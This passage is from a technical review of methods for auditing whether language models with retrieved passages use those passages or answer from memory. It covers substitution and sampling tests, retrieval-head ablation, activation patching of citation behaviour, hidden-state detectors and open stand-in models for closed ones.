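This is positive only when $p > 1/(1+c)$. More than half of the flags must be right if the two errors are equally bad, and more than a quarter if missing a remembered claim is three times as bad as a wrong flag.

High precision is hard to achieve when remembered claims are rare. Suppose 80 of 1,000 claims come from memory, and a detector catches 60% of them while wrongly flagging 20% of the rest. It produces 48 correct flags and 184 wrong ones, for a precision of 0.21. The detector is worth using only if a miss is at least 3.8 times as bad as a false alarm. If half the claims came from memory, the same detector would produce 300 correct flags and 100 wrong ones, for a precision of 0.75. Its AUROC would be the same in both cases, so a respectable AUROC can be misleading when remembered claims are rare.

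On the real claims, precision never exceeded 0.45, so flagging increased the total weighted error or left it unchanged on each of the six models when misses and false alarms counted equally. When a miss counted three times as much as a false alarm, flagging reduced the total by 32% on Qwen2.5-14B and 3% on Llama-3.1-8B, but did not reduce it on Qwen2.5-7B.

The largest reduction in weighted error was 46%, on Qwen2.5-14B, when a miss counted five times as much as a false alarm and the system flagged 35% of all claims. But about a fifth of the claims in that calculation were remembered, so flagging every claim would cut the weighted error by 20% without a detector. Many readers would also learn to ignore a warning that appears on a third of all citations, and the formula doesn't include that effect.

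An auditor who wants only the overall rate of remembered claims can tolerate mistakes on individual ones. Abbas and colleagues tried to estimate that rate by treating the detector's scores as a mixture of two groups, but the estimates were unstable and far too high. Even with 150 labelled claims, the error was about 4 percentage points, when the true rates were between 1% and 16%. They conclude that editing the passages is still necessary.

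### Sampling when the probabilities are hidden

Without log-probabilities, an auditor can fall back on counting how often each answer appears in repeated runs. In the example of the two shops, 20 requests without passages would return "fourteen" about twice for the small shop and 18 times for the famous one, which is enough to tell the shops apart.

Rare answers need far more requests. About 3,000 samples are needed for a 95% chance of seeing an output of probability 0.001 at least once, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). If an answer never appears, its estimated log-probability is minus infinity, so sampling can't replace scores that depend on small differences between unlikely answers. This matters less when checking for prior knowledge, because whether a model gives an answer once in a thousand tries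 or once in a million, it can hardly be relying on memory for it.

Rough estimates can be enough if the auditor only needs to rank claims. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), estimates of an open model's token probabilities correlated with the real values at 0.71 after one sample per position, 0.85 after four and 0.92 after sixteen.

Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, tested whether a text had been in a hosted model's training data by asking for the next word at 7,898 positions, ten times in each of three contexts. This took about 237,000 requests per model and cost $78 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, $241 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $267 for GPT-5-Chat. On an open model, taking 100 samples instead of 10 raised the method's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.84.

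Niu and colleagues also give partial credit to words with similar meanings to get more information from each sample, though they require exact matches for numbers in mathematical texts. An auditor checking facts shouldn't give this partial credit, because "thirty" would then count towards "fourteen".

Checking one fact per answer costs much less than scoring every word. Asking 200 questions 50 times each without passages takes 10,000 requests, which would cost about $3 to $11 at the prices Niu and colleagues paid. They asked for single words, so full answers would cost more. The prompt must also allow outside knowledge, because under an instruction like Fasolino's, even a fact the model has memorized would seem to have a probability of zero.

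Sampling has an advantage over log-probabilities for models that reason before answering. The reasoning has usually settled the answer before the answer's first token, so the log-probabilities of the answer don't reflect variation in the reasoning. Each new sample repeats the reasoning and may reach a different number, so the share of answers that give "fourteen" reflects the whole process. The auditor can also leave reasoning at the setting the product's users get, but then has to pay for it in every run.

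## What have ablations inside open models shown about context use?

Token probabilities mostly reflect information the model already had before it received the passages, rather than how it used them. With an open model, researchers can ablate components of the network by disabling or replacing them while the model generates an answer. The tests described so far ablated passages in the input instead.

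### Parts of the network and ways to intervene on them

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which every layer updates in two steps. First, attention heads bring in information from other positions. Each head assigns a weight to the current token and every earlier one, then adds information from them in proportion to those weights. Then a feed-forward network, or MLP, transforms each token's hidden state separately. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,024 heads.

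Only attention moves information between positions, so a fact in a passage can reach the answer only through attention heads. Researchers often associate feed-forward layers with facts learned in training, but which component is active does not reliably show whether a model is using the passage or recalling its training. *FACTUM* (2026), which presents a detector of wrong citations, reports that strong feed-forward activity helps a model cite correctly.

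To mask a component, researchers usually set its output to zero and run the model again. Masking almost any component can damage a model, so they also mask the same number of randomly chosen components as a control.

Activation patching replaces an internal state instead of deleting it. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy a state from the first run into the same place in the second, and let the second run continue. If the second run's output moves towards that of the first, the copied state carried information that helps explain why the two outputs differed.

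### Heads that copy from the context

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for attention heads that copy text from the input into the answer. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked a question that the model couldn't answer without it. One needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco on a sunny day.

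A head gets credit for copying a token if the token belongs to the needle and the head gives its largest weight to that same token in the needle as the model writes it. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set that head $h$ copies in this way, then

$$\text{retrieval score of } h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies 3 tokens of a 12-token needle scores 0.25. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model and called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. About 3% to 6% of heads qualified, and 45% to 73% scored zero.

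"Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality" studied retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy text from the context into the answer. Masking the 50 heads that scored highest for this copying, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score below 50 out of 100 on a needle test, which asks about a sentence planted in a long text. Masking random heads did much less harm. In one example, the planted sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park. With all its retrieval heads masked, a model still wrote fluently but recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. With only some of them masked, it might mention the sandwich and omit the park. On questions about recent news articles, masking retrieval heads lowered Mistral-7B's F1 by up to 23.1%.

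Masking retrieval heads had much less effect on answers that didn't need the context. When Mistral-7B answered three standard benchmarks without reasoning first, masking these heads hardly changed its scores, presumably because it was answering from memory. This suggests that using the context and recalling from memory depend on partly different components, but the evidence is indirect. One of the benchmarks, GSM8K, consists of arithmetic problems whose numbers appear in the question, and the model's score on it without reasoning may have been too low to fall much further.

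When the model reasoned before answering, masking the same retrieval heads greatly reduced its performance, because it had to refer back to the question and its earlier reasoning. A model that reasons may therefore use retrieval heads even when the facts come from memory, so activity in these heads does not by itself show that the model is using a retrieved passage.

Wu and colleagues found retrieval heads in all four model families they tested (Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral). The correlation of retrieval scores across heads was above 0.8 between a base model and its variants in the same family, but below 0.1 between families. The low correlation between families isn't surprising, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary and the eighth head of a layer needn't do the same job in two separately trained models. A closed model probably has retrieval heads too, but a list of retrieval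 heads from an open model of another family wouldn't show which of the closed model's heads they are.

The masking result also holds for newer models. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, used random five-character passphrases as needles. Masking 87 retrieval heads in OLMo-2-7B cut accuracy from 100% to 0%, and masking 58 in Qwen2.5-7B cut it from 100% to 58%. Masking the same number of random heads did not change accuracy in either model.

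Which heads count as retrieval heads depends on how one scores them. Bayram compared two reasonable methods, and the heads they selected overlapped by only 22% in Qwen2.5-7B and 47% in OLMo-2-7B. Researchers also have to judge how many heads to mask. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles text and images, masking the top 1% left considerable retrieval ability, while masking the top 5% caused severe failures, according to *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026). Masking the top 10% also made the model repeat itself much more, which looks like general damage and not just a loss of retrieval.

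### The active heads change from token to token

A list of heads that copy often on average can omit heads that are copying at a particular token. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, recorded which heads were copying as five models wrote each token of an answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads were active at a time, but 238 were active at some point. Only 28% of the heads active at either of two consecutive tokens were active at both. In the other four models, the figure was 32% to 51%.

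Lin and colleagues then ran each step once to find the active heads, discarded the token, masked those heads and ran the step again. This damaged retrieval far more than masking the same number of heads from a fixed list of the best ones. The comparison favours the changing set, because they chose its heads by checking which ones pointed to the token the model was about to write. Still, it shows retrieval doesn't depend only on a small permanent group of heads. They found a similar pattern on HotpotQA, where they scored heads by the share of their attention on the supporting facts.

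They suggest that a model may be making something up if it states a fact while no retrieval heads are active. That would be a useful warning sign for a provider to monitor, but they didn't test the idea.

Most of this research uses needles that the model can't already know, which makes copying easy to detect but leaves out facts the model already knows. If a document says that Berlin is the capital of Germany and the model already knows this, masking its retrieval heads may not change the answer, and neither may removing the document. A head might also attend to "Berlin" in document 1 as the model writes the word, even though the model would have written it anyway.

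### Which parts of Llama-3.1-8B produce a citation

Retrieval heads help explain how a fact gets from a passage into an answer, but a citation is a separate output. Van Dort and Heuss used activation patching to find the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that affect whether it cites. They gave the model a one-sentence document and a question, and told it to cite the document if relevant and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

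The researchers ran each question twice. In one run, the document contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" for a question about Uganda's capital. In the other, it contained a distractor, an unrelated fact with the same sentence structure and similar token lengths. The prompt also included the start of the answer, so they could examine the point where the model either opened a citation bracket or ended the sentence.

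Let $D$ be the raw score of the opening bracket minus that of the full stop. The effect of copying a state from the relevant run into the distractor run is

$$\text{Score} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{distractor}}}{D_{\text{relevant}} - D_{\text{distractor}}}$$

Suppose $D$ is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the distractor. If copying one head's output raises the distractor value to −2, that head restores 2/8 of the difference, for a score of 0.25. Van Dort and Heuss also patched in the opposite direction, to see which states from the distractor run would stop the model from citing.

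Many heads and feed-forward layers contributed to the citation, with no single "citation head". Citing was much easier to break than to create. Replacing the output of one head in layer 15 with its output from the distractor run removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but copying one head's output from the relevant run typically restored only 10% to 30%. We would expect this difference if several conditions must hold before the model cites.

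One condition for the citation seems to be that the document and the question name the same thing. The first feed-forward layer altered the state at "Uganda" in the document, and later components passed information from there to "Uganda" in the question. Patching the state at the second "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded identically in both runs. After that transfer, the state seems to record that the name also appeared in the document.

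Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on this shallow match. The match is clearly involved, but their distractors make it hard to tell how shallow it is, because each one names a different thing from the relevant document and also lacks the answer. A sentence such as "Entebbe is a city in Uganda" would separate these two differences, since it names the right country without giving its capital. If the model cited that sentence for the answer "Kampala", the case for a shallow match would be much stronger.

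Using patching, Van Dort and Heuss also found that the internal state at the answer token ("Kampala") was not among the states that most affected the citation. One would expect it to have a large effect if the model cited a document because it had built the answer from it. They infer that the model may produce the citation through a separate process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer.

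This is plausible, and it would explain why planting words in another passage can move a citation. But they also report a cluster of effects at the answer tokens in later layers, and describe a correct answer token as necessary for a citation, so the answer token's role is weak only by comparison. They also didn't trace how the model produces the answer, which is needed to show that the two processes are separate.

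They also changed the model's behaviour by scaling the outputs of the components they had found. Multiplying the outputs of components that promote citation by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Multiplying the outputs of components that a citation depends on by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations. On 6,808 HotpotQA questions with several documents, amplification raised the share of answers that cited exactly the required documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

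The study covers one small model, short synthetic documents and one citation format. For the patching, van Dort and Heuss kept only examples that used a single sentence template and in which the model clearly preferred to cite in one run and not in the other. A product that works with ten long web pages might choose its citations differently.

### Detectors that read internal states

Patching takes many runs and explains behaviour across a set of examples. An operator who wants to check individual answers needs a method that requires less computation, and several groups have built detectors that use internal states.

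An early example is MIRAGE, which Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. It works in two steps:

1. For each token of the answer, compare the model's probabilities with and without the context, and keep the tokens where the difference is large.
2. For each of those tokens, use gradients to estimate which context tokens most affect the model's preference for it over the token it would have favoured without the context. A gradient measures how much an output would change if an input changed slightly. The documents that contain the most influential tokens become the citations.

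On 1,144 answers in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human annotators 83.4% of the time without calibration and 86.7% with it. An entailment model that read translated text agreed 84.2% of the time. However, the annotators judged whether each document supported the answer, so the comparison measures citation correctness. MIRAGE's first step also compares runs with and without passages, so a fact the model already knows may not reach the second step, even if the model read it in a passage.

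Attention weights take less computation to obtain than gradients because the model computes them anyway, but a plain average over all heads is an unreliable guide to influence. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that removes random parts of the input for a set of training examples. It then learns how much to count each head, based on how well that head's attention weights predict the effects of the removals. Once trained, AT2 can score the sentences in a new context without further removals. It performed about as well as methods that run many ablations for every answer. Since it learns to predict the effects of removal, it should also give low scores to passages that repeat what the model learned in training.

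Another approach is to look for signs that a passage contradicts the model's memory. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) trains a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state as input, on pairs of statements. One statement in each pair matches the model's knowledge, and the other is an altered version that contradicts it. Probes for three models were 96.5% to 98.4% accurate on held-out statements from the same dataset, and 79.6% to 88.8% accurate on three other datasets used to test RAG systems.

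A provider could use such a probe to help interpret a substitution test. If the model kept the original value, the probe might indicate whether the false statement registered as a conflict. But the probe classifies each statement on its own, before the model answers, so a positive result wouldn't show that the model detected the conflict while answering. When the passage agrees with memory, the probe's result is agreement, and the answer could have come from either source.

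Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, compare the answer with the evidence. They average the model's hidden states over the most informative answer tokens to get a vector $a$, turn the retrieved text into a vector $d$ of the same length, and measure the distance between them:

$$D_M = \sqrt{(a-d)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-d)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how such differences normally vary, so a deviation in an unusual direction counts for more. The system flags an answer if the distance exceeds a threshold set on 200 labelled examples. Across five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets, its AUROC was between 0.905 and 0.948. On medical questions with Llama-3-8B, it scored 0.942 and added less than a millisecond per answer. GPT-4o, judging the same answers, scored 0.948 but took about five seconds.

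These are good results for a low-compute check of whether an answer agrees with its evidence. They don't show that LatentAudit detects use, because Yu and colleagues created the unfaithful examples by replacing the evidence with text that contradicted the answer. GPT-4o could recognise these examples slightly better than LatentAudit from the text alone. The test included no remembered answers paired with passages that happened to support them, which is the case that matters for post-rationalisation. LatentAudit was also weaker at checking agreement when the evidence was incomplete rather than contradictory. On HotpotQA, its AUROC for separating partly from fully supported answers was 0.82 to 0.86.

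Any internal detector should be compared with a text-only baseline. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) studied probes that predict whether an answer is correct. In ordinary text generation, a classifier using ten features of the visible answer matched or beat probes that used hidden states. So a high score from a hidden-state detector is weak evidence that it has found something a reader of the answer couldn't.

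### Could a provider prove the result to outsiders?

Only the provider of a closed model could run LatentAudit on it, so an outside auditor would have to trust the provider's report. Yu and colleagues partly solve this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its private inputs. The provider publishes a proof that the distance was below the threshold, and anyone can check it without seeing the weights or hidden states.

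The proof covers only the distance calculation, because proving a full run of a large model would be too slow for every answer. A hash, or digital fingerprint, ties the proof to the generated text, but the proof doesn't recompute the hidden states from that text. As the design is described, a dishonest provider could therefore supply a vector chosen to be close to the evidence. The auditor would still need other assurance that the hidden states came from the deployed model as it wrote the answer, perhaps from an inspector with access to the provider's servers.

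Yu and colleagues state that a valid proof doesn't improve the detector. Even with an honest provider, an outsider would learn only that the answer was close to the retrieved text by this measure, which doesn't show that the model used it.

### Whether tests from outside are enough

Van Dort and Heuss hold that inputs and outputs can't establish whether a citation is faithful. Tests that change the passages don't refute this, but they don't need to, because they rely on a definition of use based on its effects. Abbas and colleagues' substitution test relies on such a definition, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that text influences a model if removing it would substantially affect what the model generates. Under definitions like these, an auditor can measure use from outside the model without making claims about the mechanism.

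Such a definition has a drawback in cases like Berlin. If removing the passage has no effect, the model counts as not having used it, even if it read the answer there.

This problem can remain even when researchers can look inside the model. Activation patching also tests effects, since researchers change an internal state and see what happens to the output. If two routes inside the model can each produce "Berlin", disabling one may not change the output. But internal access gives researchers many more places to intervene and lets them observe an ordinary run without editing the passages. The table compares what the two kinds of test can establish.

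| Question | Tests from outside | Tests inside the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the answer depend on what the passage says? | Yes, by editing the passage and repeating the run | Yes, and they can also locate components that carry the effect |
| Which of two identical passages did the model read? | No | Possibly, from attention and by blocking attention to one copy |
| Did a model that kept the true value notice the false one? | Only if the answer or visible reasoning mentions it | Possibly, with a probe tested during answering |
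| Did the answer come from the passage or memory when both agree? | No, though they can show whether memory alone would have been enough | Not established by any of the methods above |

The last row matters most to the dispute, and neither side has a working test for it. Van Dort and Heuss found components that affect whether a model cites, but they leave to future work how to decide whether a particular citation is faithful. Abbas and colleagues leave open whether any signal available from outside can distinguish the information a model had from the information it used. They didn't run methods based on attention or hidden states, and acknowledge that those internal signals might carry information that the output probabilities lack.

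Running substitution and patching on the same claims in an open model could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could first check both methods on cases where the source of the answer is known. An answer about an invented fact must have come from the passage, and an answer given without a passage must have come from memory. They could then compare the two methods' results on facts that the model knows and also finds in a passage. Close agreement would make substitution a more credible alternative to examining the model's internals. If the methods disagreed, there would still be no independent label to show which was right.

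## Do findings on open models hold for a closed one?

An auditor can inspect the weights of Llama or Qwen but not those of Claude or GPT-6, so experiments on open models help the auditor only if their results also hold for closed ones. Whether they do depends on which of three easily confused claims the auditor wants to make about the closed model.

| Claim about the closed model | Example | Evidence it needs |
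| --- | --- | --- |
| It behaves the same way | It also attaches citations to remembered facts | The same behavioural test on the closed model |
| The same passages influence its answer to the same question | Removing the returns policy changes its answer too | The same removals on both models |
| It uses the same internal mechanism | It also copies the return period through retrieval heads | Interventions on the components of both models |

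Evidence for one of these doesn't necessarily establish the others. Suppose an auditor edits the passages for 100 questions, and two models each still give the original value on 10 of them. The models behave alike on average, but if they do this on different questions, the auditor can't use one model to predict which questions the other will answer from memory. Two models may also depend on the same passage but use quite different components to carry the fact into the answer.

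An auditor can test claims about behaviour on the closed model itself, without a stand-in (an open model studied in place of the closed one). Relying on a rate measured on an open model would be risky, because Llama-3.1-8B kept the original value almost twice as often as a Qwen model of nearly the same size. Stand-ins are more tempting for claims about influence and mechanism, which take many runs or internal access to test.

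### Measuring agreement between models

Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models from four families: four Llama models, four Qwen 2.5 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Their main test used 3,270 questions from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, each with a passage. They asked each model to answer "true" or "false" and recorded $\ell$, its log-odds of "true" against "false". They then removed one sentence of the prompt at a time, 27,516 in all, and recorded the change $\Delta\ell$ as that sentence's attribution.

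For a stand-in $S$ and a target $T$, they define two kinds of fidelity as squared correlations:

$$F_{\text{pred}} = r^2(\ell_S, \ell_T), \qquad F_{\text{attr}} = r^2(\Delta\ell_S, \Delta\ell_T)$$

A value of 1 means a straight line converts the stand-in's numbers exactly into the target's, and 0 means a line does not help predict them. Mechanistic fidelity applies the same calculation to an internal quantity, such as the attention each sentence receives, so it requires access to both models' internals.

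Chlenski and colleagues ran five of the models themselves and accessed the other six through hosted services. The table gives medians over pairs of models.

| What the models agree on | Two open models | Open and hosted | All pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions | 0.650 | 0.669 | 0.718 |
| Attributions, every sentence | 0.399 | 0.404 | 0.451 |
| Attributions, passage sentences only | 0.394 | 0.365 | 0.404 |
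| Average attention | 0.904 | not measurable | not measurable |

The relevant figure for a RAG audit is 0.365, because the calculation over every sentence also includes the instructions and the question. Removing the question makes most models less sure of their answer, whatever evidence they used. To estimate how much agreement this creates, Chlenski and colleagues shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts where the correct answer and both models' answers also matched. After shuffling, the median $r^2$ was still 0.175 over every sentence but only 0.017 on passage sentences, so almost all the agreement on passage sentences comes from their content.

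The agreement between the stand-in's attributions and the target's is also fairly weak, leaving nearly two thirds of the variation in the target's attributions unexplained. Five repeats of the whole test showed that random variation between runs isn't the reason, since even the noisiest pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, could have reached agreement of about 0.91. The open models agreed with each other about as poorly, so closed models aren't unusually hard to predict, and a stand-in's explanation would be doubtful even if the target were another open model.

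Three of the six hosted models are large Llama models with public weights, which Chlenski and colleagues ran through an API to save computing power. Two of these, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, had the highest attribution fidelity of any pair, at 0.826. AttriBoT's stand-ins, which worked well, were also closely related to their target. An auditor of a closed model usually has no such closely related model to use. Sharing a family name helps only a little, as median fidelity was 0.489 within families and 0.439 across them.

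### Agreeing on the answer without agreeing on the evidence

Prediction fidelity looks much higher than attribution fidelity partly because it is measured across questions with different correct answers. Suppose two models answer every question correctly, with log-odds that average +5 when the answer is "true" and −5 when it is "false", and a standard deviation of 1 around each average. Even if the two models' variation around those averages is uncorrelated, $r^2$ over an even mix of questions is $(25/26)^2$, or 0.92, because the correct answer predicts both models' log-odds. An attribution is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, so the shift due to the correct answer cancels.

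When Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by correct answer, median prediction fidelity over all pairs fell from 0.718 to 0.498 for "true" and 0.407 for "false". Attribution fidelity hardly changed, at 0.428 and 0.429 respectively. Among "true" questions that both models answered correctly, prediction fidelity fell to 0.214, below attribution fidelity at 0.559. This comparison slightly disadvantages predictions, because keeping only correct answers narrows each model's range, which tends to lower a correlation. Still, a high pooled score mostly shows that two models give the same answers.

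Prediction fidelity can still help an auditor choose a stand-in. Across the 55 pairs, it had a rank correlation of 0.94 with attribution fidelity, so the open model that best matches the target's predictions is a sensible candidate for the more expensive attribution test.

Two models that agree on one task or intervention may not agree on another. Median attribution fidelity on BoolQ fell from 0.451 to 0.168 when Chlenski and colleagues removed single words instead of sentences. On WinoGrande, where the model picks one of two options to fill a blank, median fidelity was 0.152 for sentence removals. In a separate experiment, they replaced the system prompt. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had a prediction fidelity of 0.84, but the new prompts changed their log-odds in nearly unrelated ways ($r^2$ below 0.1). Instructions strongly affect whether a model follows its passages, so an auditor who has validated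 a stand-in on sentence removals shouldn't use it to predict the effect of a new prompt.

All of this evidence comes from tasks with a few fixed answers and from target models that expose log-probabilities. The measurements use the first token the model writes, so they don't cover models that reason before answering. When a hosted model was nearly certain, the rejected label was sometimes missing from the 19 log-probabilities the service returned. The BoolQ results exclude those cases, which removed about a quarter of the sentences for the typical pair involving GPT-4.1.

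### Similar internals, different effects

Attention patterns were far more similar between open models than attributions were, with a median fidelity of 0.904. Yet the average attention one model gave a sentence explained only about 0.2% of the variation in another model's attributions. This is partly because attention is never negative, while an attribution can be positive or negative, depending on whether the sentence pushes the answer towards "true" or "false". Ignoring the direction raised the figure to about 20% across all sentences and 12–14% for passage sentences. AT2, which learns how much weight to give each attention head, shows that attention can predict the effects of removing text, so the result is evidence against simple averages more than against attention itself.

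Another internal measurement, how far a model's final hidden state moves when a sentence is removed, did better. For passage sentences, the size of this movement in an open model explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attribution. The size of the movement doesn't show which answer the sentence favoured.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) gives another reason not to infer shared mechanisms from similar internals. The study compared 16 open models on 800 reasoning problems, scoring the similarity of their hidden states from 0 to 1. It divided each model at the first layer from which a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Similarity averaged 0.875 in the earlier layers and 0.274 in the later ones. Some of the similarity is unrelated to what the models learned, since models with random weights scored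 0.864 in a control, compared with 0.612 for trained models.

Usama and Chang also trained a probe on one model to predict whether that model's answers would be correct, then applied it to the others. The probe was right 66% of the time, but removing the information it relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers. They conclude that the models share information about correctness that they barely use. The evidence for sharing is thin, since always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. Still, an auditor who finds similar information in two models hasn't shown that either one uses it.

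*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists several things "the same mechanism" could mean: components in two models might do the same job, sit at a similar depth, emerge at a similar stage of training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight space. Trott tested two of these on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using four sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models, with nine training runs per size that differed only in random seed. The heads emerged at about the same stage in every run, after roughly two billion tokens, but their positions varied considerably.

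According to *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026), earlier research found that models of different sizes use similar algorithms, though the components differ. This fits the retrieval-head scores, which correlated within model families but hardly at all between them.

A mechanism may not even carry over to a different version of the task in the same model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested whether circuits, the sets of components that researchers identify as responsible for a task, also work on variants of that task. In only 43 of 136 pairs of variants did each variant's circuit work on the other. Only one of the two circuits transferred in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. The citation components that van Dort and Heuss found in Llama might be just as specific to their task.

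An auditor can't directly test a mechanism inside a closed model, but can test for the behaviour it would produce. For example, a model that cites by matching names should sometimes cite the sentence about Entebbe for the answer "Kampala". A positive result would show that the closed model behaves this way, but would be only weak evidence for the mechanism, since other mechanisms could produce the same citation.

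### Explaining a closed model's answer with an open one

Some methods skip the comparison and use an open model to explain a closed model's answer directly. Picov and Goru (2026), in *RoPE-LIME*, do so in three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini answers the question once.
2. An open Qwen model with 8 billion parameters computes the probability of that fixed answer many times, each time with different parts of the prompt masked.
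3. A linear model fitted to the results gives each part a score. Masked prompts that stay close to the original count for more.

RoPE-LIME works even though most closed services don't let users score a fixed text, and it needs only one request to the closed model. But its scores measure how the masking changes Qwen's probabilities. GPT-4o-mini supplies only the words of the answer, so RoPE-LIME would give the same explanation if a different model had written the same words.

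To check the scores, Picov and Goru hand-labelled the five most influential words in each of 50 general-knowledge questions. RoPE-LIME had an AUROC of 0.563 against these labels, compared with 0.431 for gSMILE, an earlier method that queries GPT-4o-mini again for every altered prompt. Picov and Goru conclude that good attribution for short questions doesn't strictly require the closed model.

The labels can't support that conclusion, because they record which words a person thinks should matter. Of the two methods, only gSMILE observed how GPT-4o-mini responded to changes, and it scored below chance. Its measurements may have been too noisy, or GPT-4o-mini may have relied on words that people wouldn't pick. In the second case, the higher-scoring method would be the less accurate description of the model. Picov and Goru's other test, on HotpotQA, compared the scores with the sentences that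 the dataset marks as supporting the answer, so it didn't measure which sentences influenced the model.

The RoPE-LIME paper does not test whether Qwen's attributions transfer to GPT-4o-mini. One way to test this would be to remove the parts that RoPE-LIME ranked highest, ask GPT-4o-mini again, and check whether its answer changes more often than after removing random parts of the same length.

In *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026) use small open models to trace a GPT-4.1 agent's actions, such as cancelling a booking, to earlier steps in its record. On 1,041 questions about such actions, a system built on three small models found the annotated source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it read the record. They claim only to trace actions through the visible record, not to identify their causes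 in the acting model's internal computation.

In one of their results, a Granite model with 2 billion parameters ranked the annotated sources for Qwen3.5-9B's actions better than Qwen3.5-9B did, although Granite was much worse at reproducing those actions. That would be surprising if the ranking measured what had influenced Qwen. The ranking may instead measure how well a model finds text that would justify the action, which is still useful to know.

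### Where a stand-in did predict a closed model

Chlenski and colleagues ran the kind of check that RoPE-LIME lacks. They removed sentences from the prompts of Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o to find which passage sentence most influenced each model's answer, then measured how often the two models had the same one. To find the questions on which Qwen's result was likely to match GPT-4o's, they ranked the questions by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on a single sentence. They call this dependence support, and computing it requires no access to GPT-4o.

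Qwen and GPT-4o had the same top sentence on 82% of the third of questions with the highest support, and on 47% of the rest. On the high-support questions, picking a sentence at random would have matched GPT-4o 29% of the time, and picking the one that shared the most words with the question would have matched 63% of the time. So Qwen did better than word overlap, but much of the agreement could be had without any model. All six hosted targets showed the same pattern, matching Qwen on 76–86% of the top third and 43–53% of the rest. Ranking the questions by Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help identify where the models would agree.

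Qwen answered "true" to more than 80% of the high-support questions. When it answered "false", the match on the top third was only 53–68%. A passage often states that something is true, but a "false" answer may depend on what the passage leaves out, which removing text cannot reveal.

The stand-in was also least useful when a target answered wrongly and Qwen answered correctly. In those cases, their top sentences matched only 40–49% of the time, even on the top third. These are the cases where an auditor would most want a stand-in, but an open model that answered correctly can't be relied on to explain a closed model's mistake.

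Tests of context use have a further problem, which BoolQ wasn't designed to examine. Like the scoring model in ConSens, a small stand-in may lack facts that the hosted model remembers. Removing a passage that states such a fact will then change only the stand-in's answer, so the stand-in has high support on questions the hosted model could have answered from memory.

### How to validate a stand-in

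An auditor who wants to explain a closed model's answers with an open one should first measure how well the open model predicts the closed one's responses. If the service returns log-probabilities, the procedure could go as follows:

1. **State the claim and choose a matching intervention.** For a claim about which passage influenced an answer, remove passages. For a claim about whether the model follows an altered fact, use substitution.
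2. **Choose a stand-in.** Ask several open models and the closed one the same questions, and keep the open model whose log-odds match best.
3. **Run the same interventions on both models.** Use questions and documents like those in the audit, with the same prompt for both. Repeat some runs on the closed model to see how well it agrees with itself.
4. **Compare the effects.** Report $r^2$ and how often the two models have the same top passage, alongside the results of picking passages at random and by word overlap. Also report how many cases had missing log-probabilities.
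5. **Find where the agreement holds.** Separate questions by whether each model can answer without passages, whether its answer is correct, and how strongly the stand-in depends on one passage. Choose any cut-off on half of the sample and test it on the other half.
6. **Limit the claims to those cases, and repeat the check later.**

Hosted models change over time. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in all five of Chlenski and colleagues' repeat runs, but its attributions correlated at only 0.925 with those collected about two months earlier. For GPT-4o, the correlation with earlier attributions was 0.891, compared with 0.953 between repeat runs.

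With 200 questions and ten passages each, the removals take 2,200 requests to the closed model. If the models have the same top passage on 82% of the questions, the 95% interval is about 77% to 87%. If the auditor plans to use the stand-in only for the third of questions with the highest support, the interval for those 67 questions widens to roughly 73% to 91%.

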